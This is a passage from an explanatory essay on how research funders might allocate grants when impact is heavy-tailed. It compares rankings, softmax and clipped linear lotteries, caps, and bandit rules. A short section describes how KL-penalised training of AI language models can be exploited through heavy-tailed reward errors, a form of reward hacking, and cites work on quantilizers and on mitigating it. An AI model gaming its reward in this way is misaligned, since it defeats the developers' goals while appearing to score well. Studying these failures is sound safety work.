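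Baseline funding does better by keeping people in unpopular areas. Under a lottery, a scientist working far from the known hills soon goes two rounds without money and leaves, and the replacement usually joins a crowd elsewhere. If 60 percent of the money is awarded by competition, Sakamoto's formula implies that such a scientist lasts about 3 rounds under the lottery and about 10 under baseline funding, which may be long enough to find a new hill.

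The model assumes that the number of projects a scientist completes is proportional to their funding, however small, which favours baseline funding. With 40 percent of the budget divided among 20 people, each gets one unit a round, compared with 4 units for a lottery winner. If every project needed at least 2 units, scientists with only baseline funding could not complete any, while lottery winners still could.

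In the *Talent vs Luck* simulation, too, equal shares did slightly better than a draw. The simulation's measure builds in an extreme form of diminishing returns, because more money adds nothing to it once a person has passed the starting capital of 10 units. Equal shares give each person 80 units over a career, so it isn't surprising that nearly everyone passes that level. The simulation also has no minimum grant size.

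### Infinite means

When the tail index is 1 or less, the mean is infinite and expected impact can't rank the options, but spreading money can still be better. *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for independent bets that all follow the same Pareto law with such a tail index, a more even split of the stake has a higher chance of exceeding any given total. This property, called first-order stochastic dominance, means that anyone who prefers more to less should choose the even split, whatever their attitude to risk.

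Suppose the funder splits a stake among n bets. For one of them to produce a very large total x by itself, its outcome has to be n times as large as a single full bet would need. Under a Pareto law this is n^(−a) times as likely, but there are now n bets that could do it. The chance of a very large total therefore changes by a factor of about

n × n^(−a) = n^(1 − a).

Splitting a budget equally among ten independent bets, instead of placing it all on one, multiplies the chance of exceeding a very high threshold by about 3.2 at a tail index of 0.5 and by about 0.32 at an index of 1.5. At an index of exactly 1, the factor approaches 1 as the threshold rises, but splitting keeps a small advantage at any finite high threshold. For example, a single bet with a minimum return of 1 has a 10 percent chance of returning more than 10, while an equal split between two such bets has an 11.5 percent chance.

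The result doesn't hold when the mean is finite. Any two ways of splitting the same stake among identical bets then have the same mean, so neither can have a higher chance of exceeding each possible total, since that would give it a higher mean. A funder who cares only about expected impact is indifferent between them, and only a funder who dislikes risk has a reason to spread the money.

A ceiling on outcomes makes the mean finite, but the more even split keeps part of its advantage. Suppose the tail index is 1 or less, no outcome can exceed a million times the minimum, and the funder compares a 50–50 split with a 25–75 split. A result by Chen and colleagues implies that the even split is at least as likely to exceed any given total up to 250,000 times the minimum. Both splits have the same expected total, so the uneven split must have a better chance of reaching the very largest totals.

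The theorem also depends on the exact shape of the distribution. The St. Petersburg lottery, which pays 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on, is close to a Pareto law with a tail index of 1. Yet splitting a stake three ways gives a 76.2 percent chance of ending up below 8, against 75 percent for a single ticket. The theorem doesn't cover a funder who has put more money on a bet they know has a heavier tail than another. In simulations of that case by Chen and colleagues, evening out the stakes didn't seem to dominate.

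This is another argument for a funder with identical candidates to split the money evenly rather than draw lots. A draw that gives all the money to one of ten such candidates is a single bet, so the even split dominates it.

### Investing in every credible startup

Claims that returns have infinite means are most common in venture capital. Othman (2019), then head of data science at the startup investing platform AngelList, studied thousands of seed-stage deals, in which companies raise their earliest outside money. He concluded that investors would increase their expected return by investing in every credible deal, and that missing the best one can cause "a theoretically infinite amount of regret". In an interview, Kauffman Fellows' *Venture Returns with Abe Othman of AngelList* (2019), he added that any selective policy will eventually do worse than investing in everything, unless the investor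 has perfect foresight. Othman (2020), in *What AngelList Data Says About Power-Law Returns In Venture Capital*, estimated that a fund covering the whole early-stage market would beat about three-quarters of venture funds.

AngelList has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it runs the Access Fund, which invests broadly in early-stage companies. The advice may also be hard to follow. In September 2026, Othman published an article on AngelList's blog titled *The Impossibility of "Indexing" Seed*.

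Many writers describe startup returns by the exponent of the probability density, which is one higher than the tail index used here. An exponent of 1.9 therefore corresponds to a tail index of 0.9, and the mean is infinite when the exponent is 2 or less. It is hard to tell whether the index for startup returns is really below 1. *Economic returns of research*, which applies the Pareto law to scientific discoveries, warns that any estimate based on a small number of major discoveries is highly unreliable.

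The intuition behind the advice is sound if the mean is infinite. With a tail index of 0.5, the total return from a large number of deals averages only about twice the largest single return, so an investor who misses the best deal loses about half of the total. But an investor who backs only half of the deals can put twice as much into each. Suppose this investor picks the half that contains the best deal nine times out of ten. In those cases, the chosen deals produce about three-quarters of the total return, from the best deal and about half of the rest. With doubled stakes, the investor then earns about one and a half times as much as someone who backed every deal.

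The claim is still false with the word "eventually" in it, because when the mean is infinite, a deal worth more than all the earlier ones together comes along sooner or later. If the choosy investor has rejected that deal, the investor who backs everything takes the lead. If the choosy investor has backed it, with twice the stake, the choosy investor takes the lead back.

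## How regularisation turns a ranking into a lottery

A funder with one grant who maximises expected score gives it to the top candidate with certainty. A lottery over the same scores becomes optimal only if the funder also penalises uneven chances. Regularisation subtracts this penalty from the expected score, and the form of the penalty determines who enters the draw and with what chance.

### The softmax lottery

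Sorzano and Pueche-Granados base their penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another. For a draw with one grant and n candidates, the distance from a uniform lottery is

KL = sum of π_i × ln(n × π_i).

It is 0 when everyone has the same chance and ln n when one candidate is certain to win. The funder picks the chances that maximise

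sum of π_i × s_i − T × KL,

where s_i is the score of candidate i. The temperature T is the price of unevenness, in the same units as the scores.

Giving candidate i a sliver more chance changes this total by s_i − T × (ln(n × π_i) + 1) per unit of chance. If the figure is higher for one candidate than for another, the funder gains by moving chance between them. At the best allocation it is therefore equal for everyone, which makes ln π_i equal to s_i/T plus a constant, so

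π_i = exp(s_i/T) / sum over all j of exp(s_j/T).

This is the softmax lottery. It gives every candidate some chance, because the penalty makes raising any candidate's chance slightly above zero worth more than the resulting reduction in the others' chances.

Sorzano and Pueche-Granados write the objective as (1 − α) times the expected score minus α × τ times the KL divergence. Dividing by 1 − α doesn't change which chances are best, and it shows that

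T = ατ/(1 − α).

α and τ therefore affect the chances only through T. For example, an α of 0.5 with a τ of 0.2 gives the same chances as an α of 0.2 with a τ of 0.8. As α goes to 0, so does T, and the draw turns into a ranking. The search for the highest-impact settings ended there.

If four candidates have scores of 1.0, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and T is 0.2, their chances are about 68, 25, 6 and 1 percent, and the effective number of recipients is 1.9.

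| Rule | Expected score | KL | Penalty (T × KL) | Score minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fund the top candidate | 1.00 | 1.39 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Softmax lottery | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| Uniform lottery | 0.625 | 0 | 0 | 0.625 |

To award several grants, Sorzano and Pueche-Granados draw one winner, remove that candidate and draw again from the rest. With two grants, these four candidates would have chances of about 96, 80, 19 and 4 percent of winning one. Each winner then gets a fixed seed grant, and a formula that favours high scores divides the remaining money among the winners.

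### The scale of the scores

The odds between two candidates in a softmax lottery depend only on the difference between their scores. A lead equal to the temperature T multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and a lead of ten times T multiplies them by about 22,000. Heavy-tailed scores contain leads of that size. If four candidates have expected impacts of 100, 10, 2 and 1, a T of 10 gives the top candidate a chance of over 99.9 percent.

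| Rule | Worth 100 | Worth 10 | Worth 2 | Worth 1 | Expected impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, T = 10 | 99.98% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 99.98 |
| Softmax, T = 50 | 69.2% | 11.4% | 9.8% | 9.6% | 70.7 |
| Softmax on percentile scores, T = 0.2 | 71.8% | 20.6% | 5.9% | 1.7% | 74.0 |
| Chance proportional to impact | 88.5% | 8.8% | 1.8% | 0.9% | 89.4 |

Raising T to 50 spreads the chances, but the candidate worth 10 then has hardly better odds than the one worth 1. No single temperature works for both gaps. At a T of 10, the lottery is practically a ranking for the first grant, but the candidate worth 10 would win a second grant only 54 percent of the time, which is close to an even draw.

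When scores are heavy-tailed, a larger pool needs a larger T to keep the draw from concentrating on the top few candidates. The KL divergence from a uniform lottery over n candidates can't exceed ln n, so with 4,400 candidates the penalty for choosing one with certainty is at most 8.4 × T. If scores follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 and a tail index of 1.5, the best of 4,400 has a median score of about 340, while the average candidate scores 3. With a T of 10, the penalty is at most 84, which is far too small to spread the draw beyond the top few. The best score grows as a power of n and the maximum penalty only as its logarithm, so any fixed T becomes too small once the pool is large enough.

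Percentile scores, which Sorzano and Pueche-Granados use, prevent this because no lead can exceed 1. At a T of 0.2, a softmax lottery over 4,400 evenly spaced percentile scores has an effective number of about 1,700. But a funder who sees only percentiles can't tell how much impact the lottery sacrifices. In the third row of the table, the four candidates score 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and the draw sacrifices 26 percent of the impact that ranking would yield. Four candidates worth 1.03, 1.02, 1.01 and 1.00 have the same percentile scores and the same chances, but the draw sacrifices only 0.4 percent.

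A middle course is to apply softmax to the logarithms of the scores. Each chance is then proportional to the score raised to the power 1/T, so for a given T a tenfold lead always means the same odds, whatever the units. With T at 1, this is the simple weighted lottery in the last row. But taking logarithms means the funder is maximising the average logarithm of impact, which counts the step from 1 to 10 as equal to the step from 10 to 100.

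### The clipped linear lottery

A different penalty uses squares. The sum of the squared chances is smallest when everyone has the same chance, and for a fixed number of grants it is inversely proportional to the effective number of recipients. Suppose the funder has k grants and maximises

sum of π_i × s_i − (c/2) × sum of π_i²,

with every chance between 0 and 1 and the chances adding up to k. An extra unit of chance for candidate i is now worth s_i − c × π_i. Setting this equal for everyone in the draw gives a straight line:

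π_i = w × s_i + b, cut off at 0 and 1,

where the slope w is 1/c. The intercept b is whatever makes the chances add up to k, and a computer can find it by raising or lowering b until they do. Goldberg and colleagues call this rule the Clipped Linear Lottery. They describe it as the closest valid set of chances to the scaled scores w × s_i, which comes to the same thing, because minimising the squared distance to those scaled scores means maximising the objective above.

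Their example has four candidates, two grants, a slope of 2 and an intercept of −0.6. A candidate with a score of 0.4 gets a chance of 2 × 0.4 − 0.6, or 0.2, and one with a score of 0.7 gets 0.8. Anyone at 0.3 or below has no chance, and anyone at 0.8 or above is certain to win. If the other two of the four candidates fall one in each of those outer ranges, the chances are 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1, which add up to two, the number of grants.

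The rule produces the three groups of an ordinary partial lottery (accept, draw, reject), but in the middle group the chance of acceptance rises steadily with score. The draw covers a band of scores 1/w wide, here half a point. Extra money never lowers anyone's chance, which Goldberg and colleagues say some existing lottery designs can't guarantee.

### Smoothness and its price

The rule uses a straight line for stability. Goldberg and colleagues call a rule L-smooth if changing the reviews by a total of δ changes the candidates' chances by a total of at most L × δ. Suppose each candidate's score is the average of r reviews on a scale from 0 to 1, and one reviewer raises a mark by δ. The average rises by δ/r, and the candidate's chance rises by at most w × δ/r. The chances now add up to more than k, so the intercept has to fall, which lowers the chances by at most the same amount in total.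 The total change is at most 2w × δ/r, so a slope of w = L × r/2 makes the rule L-smooth.

Regret, the shortfall from top-k ranking, has a limit too. Because the chosen chances are the best under the penalised objective, shifting them slightly towards the top-k winners can't gain more score than it adds in penalty. Working this through gives

regret ≤ (1/w) × (sum of π_i over the top k − sum of all π_i²) ≤ k(1 − k/n)/(4w).

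The expression in the middle is largest when each of the top k has a chance of (1 + k/n)/2 and everyone else has a chance of k/(2n).

With 10 grants, 100 candidates, three reviews each and a slope of 2.5, the regret is at most 0.9, where the winners' scores add up to at most 10. The regret of a uniform lottery can reach 9. If one reviewer changes a mark by one point on a ten-point scale, that candidate's chance of a grant changes by at most 9 percentage points. Goldberg and colleagues also prove that no equally smooth rule can guarantee a regret below 0.81 in this case.

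Softmax can be equally smooth, but the bound on its worst-case regret is about 7.5 times as high here, and the ratio grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. The extra regret comes from the many weak candidates who each keep a small chance of funding. Suppose one candidate in a pool of 1,000 scores 1 and the others score 0. A softmax lottery with a temperature of 0.2 gives the good candidate a 13 percent chance, while a clipped linear lottery with the same smoothness guarantee is certain to fund that candidate.

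The uncertainty in the scores can also guide the choice of slope. If every score has an interval extending at least d on either side, a slope of 1/(2d) or more ensures that no candidate wins while another whose interval lies entirely above theirs loses. For d = 0.1, this means a slope of at least 5. With three reviews, a one-point change could shift a candidate's chance by up to 19 percentage points at a slope of 5.

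### Tests on real reviews

Goldberg and colleagues tested the rules on 3,710 accepted papers from ICLR 2025, 4,034 accepted papers from NeurIPS 2024 (another large machine-learning conference) and 353 proposals to the Swiss National Science Foundation. For the conferences, they simulated choosing which accepted papers get a talk. They first examined two existing designs that use intervals around the scores, the Swiss foundation's procedure and MERIT. For each dataset, they tried every one-point change to a single review and kept the change that shifted the most probability in total. The table shows how much that change moved the most affected candidate's chance when 10 percent of candidates win.

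| Reviews | MERIT | Swiss procedure |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025 | 31 points | 53 points |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 32 points | 63 points |
| Swiss National Science Foundation | 47 points | 92 points |

These are worst cases, and most one-point changes presumably do much less. But with half the NeurIPS papers winning, a one-point change under MERIT shifted selection probability equivalent to about 100 of the roughly 2,000 places. At the same regret, the clipped linear lottery was much smoother than either design, even though the comparison used its theoretical worst case and the other designs' actual results on these data.

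The clipped linear lottery had lower regret than softmax at every level of smoothness on every dataset. The gap narrowed when a third or half of the candidates won, because there were then fewer candidates below the cutoff who could take a place from a better one.

All of these results measure regret in review scores, not in later impact. A scale that ends at 10 can't record that one proposal is worth a hundred others. If two proposals with scores of 0.7 and 0.4 are selected with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, the expected score is 0.06 lower than if the stronger one were always selected. If their true values are 100 and 1, the expected value is about 20 lower.

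### Caps

A funder can also cap each candidate's chance instead of using a penalty. If no candidate may have more than a 50 percent chance, the best allocation gives 50 percent to each of the top two. In general, a cap of C gives a chance of C to each of the top 1/C candidates, rounded down, and any remaining probability to the next one.

| Rule | Chances for scores 1.0, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 | Expected score | Chances for impacts 100, 10, 2, 1 | Expected impact |
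|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, T = 0.2 | 68%, 25%, 6%, 1% | 0.91 | 100%, 0, 0, 0 | 100 |
| Clipped linear, slope 2 | 70%, 30%, 0, 0 | 0.94 | 100%, 0, 0, 0 | 100 |
| Cap of 50% | 50%, 50%, 0, 0 | 0.90 | 50%, 50%, 0, 0 | 55 |

A cap uses only the order of the candidates, so heavy-tailed scores can't concentrate all the probability on one of them. For the same reason, it loses more value than any other rule when the top candidate really is worth ten times the next. It is also unstable, because under a 50 percent cap a tiny change in scores that moves the third candidate past the second raises the third's chance from 0 to 50 percent, at the second's expense.

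Drawing evenly from the top tenth of a pool sets this kind of cap, because no candidate's chance can exceed ten times its chance in a uniform lottery over the whole pool. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, proposed this rule for software agents under the name quantilizer. According to MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, the concern was that a program that maximises an objective may do harm if the objective leaves out something its operators care about. If one candidate in 1,000 would do serious damage, a draw from the top tenth picks a harmful one at most one time in 100, even if all the harmful candidates have fooled reviewers into ranking them at the top. Funding only the highest-ranked candidate could pick a harmful one every time.

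### What could justify the penalty

All of these rules lower the expected score by construction. The proof that some ranking always does at least as well as a lottery covers any objective that doesn't depend on the chances themselves. A penalty on uneven chances makes the objective depend on them, so the funder needs a reason to care about the chances beyond what the scores already include.

One proposed reason is that deciding takes effort. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, start from three assumptions about the effort of narrowing down a set of possibilities. The effort depends only on the probability p of what remains, adds up over successive steps, and is greater when p is smaller. The only function that satisfies all three is a multiple of −ln p. A decision-maker who must spend this effort to move from initial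 chances to final ones maximises expected utility minus a KL penalty, which gives the softmax formula. Sorzano and Pueche-Granados cite this work in support of their lottery.

The argument doesn't fit a funder who already has the scores. A computer can find the largest of 4,400 scores almost instantly, yet the formula's penalty for doing so can reach 8.4 × T. The effort goes into producing the scores, which Matějka and McKay model directly in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*. Their decision-maker chooses what to learn about the options, incurs a penalty of λ for each unit of information, and then takes the option that looks best. Given the options' true values, the choice probabilities follow a softmax formula with λ in place of T, adjusted for the decision-maker's prior beliefs.

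The randomness in that model comes from imperfect information, not from drawing lots. Suppose one of two candidates is worth 1, the other is worth nothing, and the funder has no idea which. If λ is 1, the best plan is to buy a review that is right 73 percent of the time and follow it. If the funder instead held a lottery that gave the reviewer's choice a 73 percent chance, it would fund the right candidate only 61 percent of the time. So good decisions can produce a softmax pattern even when softmax is not a good rule for making them.

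Matějka and McKay's decision-maker also ignores an option known to duplicate another, while a softmax lottery gives duplicates an advantage. At a T of 0.2, a candidate with a score of 0.8 has a 27 percent chance of winning against one with a score of 1.0. Submitting the same proposal twice raises that to 42 percent. The clipped linear lottery has the same weakness, and at a slope of 2 the chance rises from 30 to 40 percent.

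Stability is a better reason for some funders to use a lottery. If a single mark can decide an application, applicants may reasonably call the result arbitrary, and a smooth rule removes that complaint. Fairness also supports a smooth rule. According to Goldberg and colleagues, Bairaktari and co-authors proved in 2023 that the clipped linear rule gives the highest expected score if candidates with similar scores must have similar chances. But stability adds nothing to impact, because the jump in a ranking occurs between two candidates with nearly equal scores, and choosing the wrong one loses little. Goldberg and colleagues leave to future work whether smoother lotteries reduce arguments among reviewers or seem more legitimate to applicants. A funder who can divide the money could instead use the same formula to set budget shares, which would make awards stable without a draw.

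Sorzano and Pueche-Granados base their own case on policy goals. They accept that maximising impact doesn't produce exploration, diversity or a new generation of researchers, and they want funders to add these goals explicitly. A penalty on uneven chances is a blunt way to do so, because it doesn't favour the candidates who serve those goals. A newcomer and an established researcher with the same low score get the same chance. A funder who wants newcomers can reserve two grants in ten for them and rank each group separately, and will then know exactly how much expected impact the policy gives up.

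They also argue that broad support gives a funder a chance at breakthroughs nobody can predict. In a single round, this doesn't favour a lottery over a ranking. If every grant has a 1 percent chance of a breakthrough regardless of who holds it, 100 grants produce one on average, however the winners are chosen. Giving more grants helps, which is a reason to divide the money more widely but not to use a lottery.

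### Errors in the score

The remaining justification is caution about the scores. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) shows that maximising a penalised score is equivalent to playing against an imaginary opponent who can alter the scores within limits. With the KL penalty, the opponent can lower some scores if it raises others, as long as the average of exp(cut/T) across candidates is at most 1, where a raise counts as a negative cut. In the first example above, the opponent's worst move is to cut the top score by 0.20, leave the next one alone and raise the other two by 0.30 and 0.60. All four candidates then score 0.80, so the funder has no reason to prefer one over another.

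This protects against only one pattern of errors. A funder who knows something about the real errors would do better to shrink the scores and rank the results. The protection is also limited, because the opponent can cut any one score by at most T × ln n, which is 0.28 here, and a heavy-tailed error can be far larger.

Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL penalty can fail badly in that case. They studied AI language models that developers train to earn high scores, with a KL penalty for moving away from the original model's behaviour. If scores are heavy-tailed, some change in behaviour raises the average score by any chosen amount with almost no penalty. Suppose scores follow a Pareto law with a minimum of 1 and a tail index of 1.5, so the average is 3. Scores above a million then occur once in a billion cases. If the model changes so that they occur once in 100,000 cases, the average score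 rises to about 33, while the KL divergence stays below 0.0001. If those extreme scores are errors, true value hardly changes. The theorem shows that such behaviour exists, but not that training will find it. The penalty does work when errors are thin-tailed and independent of true value.

Squared penalties offer more protection because they heavily penalise making a rare event many times more likely. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that a family of penalties including a squared one keeps the rise in the average score finite for many heavy-tailed distributions. The theorem doesn't cover Pareto distributions, whose tails are heavier still.

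A general inequality in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) limits the average error among the candidates a funder chooses. This average can't exceed √(n/N) times the root-mean-square error in the pool, where n is the number of candidates and N is the effective number of recipients. With 4,400 candidates, this factor is about 30 when N is 5 and about 3 when N is 440. For a given pool, the limit depends only on N, so it is the same for equal grants to the top 440 candidates as for any lottery with an N of 440. The inequality applies only if the errors have finite variance, which rules out Pareto errors with a tail index of 2 or less.

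A linear lottery does have one advantage over a ranking under this approach. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proves that a squared penalty can guarantee an improvement in true value when the score merely correlates with it, and reports that in simulated tasks this penalty often beat the KL penalty. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the required strength as σ × √(1 − r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the scores and r is their correlation with true value. Applied to a funder, the guarantee holds if

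rise in average score > σ × √(1 − r²) × √(n/N − 1).

Suppose scores follow a bell curve and a funder takes the top 10 percent. This raises the average score by 1.76σ and makes the last factor 3, so the guarantee requires a correlation above 0.81. A lottery that gives every applicant a chance, with odds that rise gently with score, meets the condition at any positive correlation.

But the guarantee can mean giving up most of the gain from ranking. With a correlation of 0.2 and scores within three standard deviations of the average, the steepest such lottery guarantees a gain in true value of 0.03 standard deviations. If the errors have no harmful pattern, the lottery yields 0.07, while funding the top 10 percent would yield 0.35.

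## Exploration and exploitation over repeated rounds

Suppose a funder can back a known option that yields 1 per round or an unknown one that yields 5 per round with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. In a single round the known option is better, because the unknown one yields 0.5 on average. If the funder chooses again every round, and one trial reveals what the unknown option yields, the funder can try it once and return to the known option if it fails. Over n rounds, this plan yields on average

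0.1 × 5n + 0.9 × (n − 1) = 1.4n − 0.9,

compared with n for the known option. That is 1.9 against 2 over two rounds and 3.3 against 3 over three, so trying the unknown option first pays from three rounds on. The trial costs 0.5 on average, and in return the funder has a one-in-ten chance of gaining 4 in every later round.

Exploration means choosing an option to learn about it, and exploitation means choosing what looks best now. Exploration is worth more when the unknown option's possible yields are more spread out. Suppose a known option yields 1 every round. An unknown option that yields 1.5 with probability 1/3 and otherwise nothing is worth trying only if there are at least five rounds. An option certain to yield 0.5 has the same average but is never worth trying. Heavy tails therefore favour exploration, provided that an option's yield persists from round to round. Raffle winnings are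 very skewed, but buying a ticket gives no information about the next draw. Since most proposals run only once, a funder has to learn about something that recurs, such as a researcher, a field or a way of selecting proposals.

Exploration is more valuable when there are more unknown options. With ten rounds and plenty of unknown options like the first one, the best plan is to keep trying new ones until one succeeds or only two rounds remain. This plan yields 20.9 on average, compared with 13.1 when there is just one unknown option and 10 without exploring. Slow results reduce the value of exploration. If a trial's result arrives ten rounds late, trying a single unknown option is worthwhile only if there are at least 13 rounds, instead of at least three.

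None of these plans involves chance. The averaging proof for a single round also applies to whole plans, so the best non-random plan does at least as well as any random one.

### What chance adds

If several unknown options look the same to a funder, drawing lots is no better than going in alphabetical order. Drawing lots helps when several funders choose without consulting each other. Suppose two funders face the same ten unknown options, each with a 10 percent chance of being good. If both start at the top of the alphabet, they try the same option and have a 10 percent chance of finding a good one. If each draws at random, the chance that at least one of them finds a good option is 18.1 percent. If they agreed to try different options, it would be 19 percent.

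Chance also helps when a funder has to make many awards before any results arrive. A rule that always picks the option with the highest current estimate keeps picking the same one until the estimate changes. The funder learns no more from giving ten grants to one unknown option than from giving it one, but spreading them across ten options gives a 65 percent chance of finding a good one. A draw is a convenient way to spread the grants, though taking the options in turn also works.

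The strongest reason to use chance is to get data on candidates that a ranking would reject. Funded grants alone say little about a ranking, because they cover a narrow range of scores. Suppose a programme has 1,000 applicants and 100 grants. It gives 90 grants to the top-ranked applicants and draws the other ten winners from the remaining 910. Each of the ten then stands for 91 applicants, and their average result is an unbiased estimate of what the rejected group would have achieved. More generally, if the funder knows every candidate's selection probability π_i and none is zero, then

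estimated total for the whole pool = sum over funded candidates of outcome/π_i.

A top-k ranking gives most candidates no chance of selection, so it can't produce this estimate. If staff choose the ten by hand, they will favour applicants who stand out, as NIH staff did when they funded grants out of order.

Heavy tails make these data slow to gather. If 1 percent of rejected proposals would lead to a breakthrough, ten grants awarded at random among them will produce no breakthrough about 90 percent of the time. It takes about 300 random grants, or 30 rounds of this programme, for a 95 percent chance of at least one.

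### Three rules for repeated choice

Statisticians call the general problem a multi-armed bandit, after the slot machine. Each option is an arm with an unknown average yield, and the aim is to keep regret low over many rounds. Suppose a funder has made 20 grants in field A, of which 8 succeeded, and 2 grants in field C, both of which failed.

An epsilon-greedy rule picks an option at random in a small fixed share of rounds and otherwise picks the option with the best average so far. If this share is 10 percent, field C has a 5 percent chance of getting the next grant. That chance stays the same after 200 failures, because the share doesn't depend on how much the funder has learned. The exploration share in Sorzano and Pueche-Granados's formula is also fixed.

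An upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule adds a margin for uncertainty to each average and picks the highest total. A standard version for successes and failures uses

average + √(2 × ln t/s),

where t is the number of grants so far and s is the number that went to this option. Field A gets 0.40 + 0.56, or 0.96, and field C gets 0 + 1.76, so the next grant goes to C. If C keeps failing, its margin shrinks. After five more failures, its total is just below A's, and the funder returns to A. The rule involves no chance at all.

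Thompson sampling starts from a belief about each option's success rate, for example that every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and updates it after each result. To make a choice, the rule draws one possible rate for each option from the current beliefs and picks the option with the highest draw. Each choice is therefore a weighted lottery in which an option's chance of selection is the probability, under the funder's current beliefs, that it is the best.

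| Rule | Chance that C gets the next grant | After five more failures |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average so far | 0% | 0% |
| Epsilon-greedy, 10 percent exploration | 5% | 5% |
| Upper confidence bound | 100% | 0% |
| Thompson sampling | 22% | 3% |
| Uniform lottery | 50% | 50% |

If ten grants had to go out before the next result, the UCB rule would give all ten to C, and Thompson sampling would give C about two.

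The rules also differ in how fast their regret grows. If the true success rates are 0.4 for A and 0.1 for C, epsilon-greedy keeps losing 0.015 successes per grant, which adds up to about 150 over 10,000 grants. A uniform lottery loses 0.15 per grant, or 1,500, because it never uses what the funder has learned. Under the other two rules, regret grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of grants, so going from 1,000 grants to 10,000 raises it by about a third.

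### Learning from heavy-tailed results

All these rules need a good estimate of each option's mean, which is hard to get when tails are heavy. Consider the option from an earlier section that yields 1 with probability 0.99 and 500 with probability 0.01, for a mean of 5.99. There is an 82 percent chance that its first 20 trials all yield 1, in which case a funder who relies on the sample average will abandon it for an option that yields 2 for certain. If any of the 20 trials yields 500, the sample average is at least 25.95, more than four times the true mean.

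Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2012), in *Bandits with heavy tail*, adapted the UCB rule to heavy-tailed outcomes by replacing the sample average with more robust estimates. One is a truncated mean, which counts an outcome as zero if it exceeds a cap that rises with the number of trials. Another is the median of means, which divides the trials into blocks and takes the median of the block averages, so one enormous outcome can distort only one block's average.

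If the funder accepts a 1 percent chance of error, the truncated mean for the option with a mean of 5.99 ignores outcomes of 500 until about the 460th trial. By then, the option will have produced four or five of them on average. Even after 460 trials, the estimate's guaranteed margin of error is about 20. If the funder accepts only a one-in-10,000 chance of error, that margin rises to 28, while the margin for the plain average rises from 40 to about 400. The difference matters because a UCB rule makes a great many comparisons and can tolerate very few errors. According to *No-Regret Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2021), a rule that puts valid margins around plain averages ends up exploring at random. *A General Recipe for the Analysis of Randomized Multi-Armed Bandit Algorithms* (2023) shows that randomised rules can also use a truncated mean.

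With robust estimates, a finite variance is enough for regret to grow as slowly as it does under a bell curve. When the variance is infinite, regret still grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, but telling two similar options apart takes many more trials. If the options' outcomes have a tail index a between 1 and 2, and one option's average is lower than the best by Δ, the number of trials that the weaker option needs is roughly proportional to

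(1/Δ)^(a/(a − 1)).

Halving the gap between two options' mean outcomes multiplies the number of trials needed to tell them apart by 4 when the variance is finite, by 8 at a tail index of 1.5 and by 64 at an index of 1.2. Bubeck and colleagues proved that no rule can avoid this dependence on the gap.

The robust estimates don't help if the mean is infinite. In that case, *Breaking the Moments Condition Barrier* (2021) averages the medians of several blocks of data. This finds the middle of a symmetric distribution, but when outcomes are lopsided, it favours options with good typical results, the same mistake as ranking by the median.

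### Not knowing how heavy the tails are

Bubeck and colleagues' rule needs a limit on how heavy the tails are, and a funder seldom has one. Without it, the funder has to keep testing options that look poor, because an option that usually yields little may occasionally produce a very large success. Genalti and Metelli (2026) showed in *Parameter-Free Heavy-Tailed Bandits* that if the variance is finite but the funder doesn't know its size, the best guarantee on regret over T rounds grows as T^(2/3) instead of √T. Over a million rounds, that is about ten times as much regret, leaving aside constants and logarithms.

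The funder can achieve the guarantee with a simple rule, which is to try every option equally often for a set period, compare the medians of means, and then put everything into the winner. Genalti and Metelli also proved that protecting against hidden successes must make the rule worse on easy problems. No rule can keep regret small relative to T for every possible tail, because as the tail index approaches 1, the number of trials needed grows without limit.

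Some heavy-tailed options give early signs of how good they are, because their moderately large successes indicate that larger ones are likely. Do and Nguyen (2026), in *Visible Tails*, call an option visible if the part of its mean that comes from outcomes too rare to have appeared yet is at most a fixed multiple of the standard error of the outcomes that have appeared. A Pareto law with a tail index of 1.5 and a minimum of 1 meets this condition. After about 100 trials, the missing top 1 percent contributes 0.62 to the mean and the standard error of the rest is 0.23, so the ratio is 2.7. After about 10,000 trials, the ratio is 1.9.

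The option that yields either 1 or 500 is invisible because every trial yields exactly 1 until the first 500 appears. Until then the standard error is zero, and no multiple of it can cover the missing 4.94. Do and Nguyen give a rule that sets aside the most extreme outcomes and adds a margin based on the spread of the rest. On visible options, it performs about as well as if the funder knew the tails. They also prove that a rule with a limited budget for exploring poor-looking options will do badly when the best option is invisible. To avoid missing one-in-100 successes, a rule has to budget hundreds of trials for every poor-looking option.

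Few grant programmes could run that many comparable trials. Programmes can probably learn from experience when large successes come with many moderate ones, as in a Pareto distribution. For all-or-nothing bets, they have to estimate the chances of success in advance.

### When only the best find counts

Sometimes only the best result matters. A company searching for a drug may develop only the best molecule it finds. Carpentier and Valko (2026), in *Extreme bandits*, which first appeared in 2014, study a searcher who tries several sources in turn and keeps only the largest value. If a source's outcomes exceed a large x with probability of about C × x^(−a), for a above 1, then the largest of n outcomes averages about

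(n × C)^(1/a) × Γ(1 − 1/a),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. As n grows, the tail index matters far more than the mean.

| Pareto source | Mean | Average total from 100 trials | Average best of 100 | Average best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum 3, tail index 3 | 4.5 | 450 | 19 | 41 |
| Minimum 1, tail index 1.5 | 3 | 300 | 58 | 268 |

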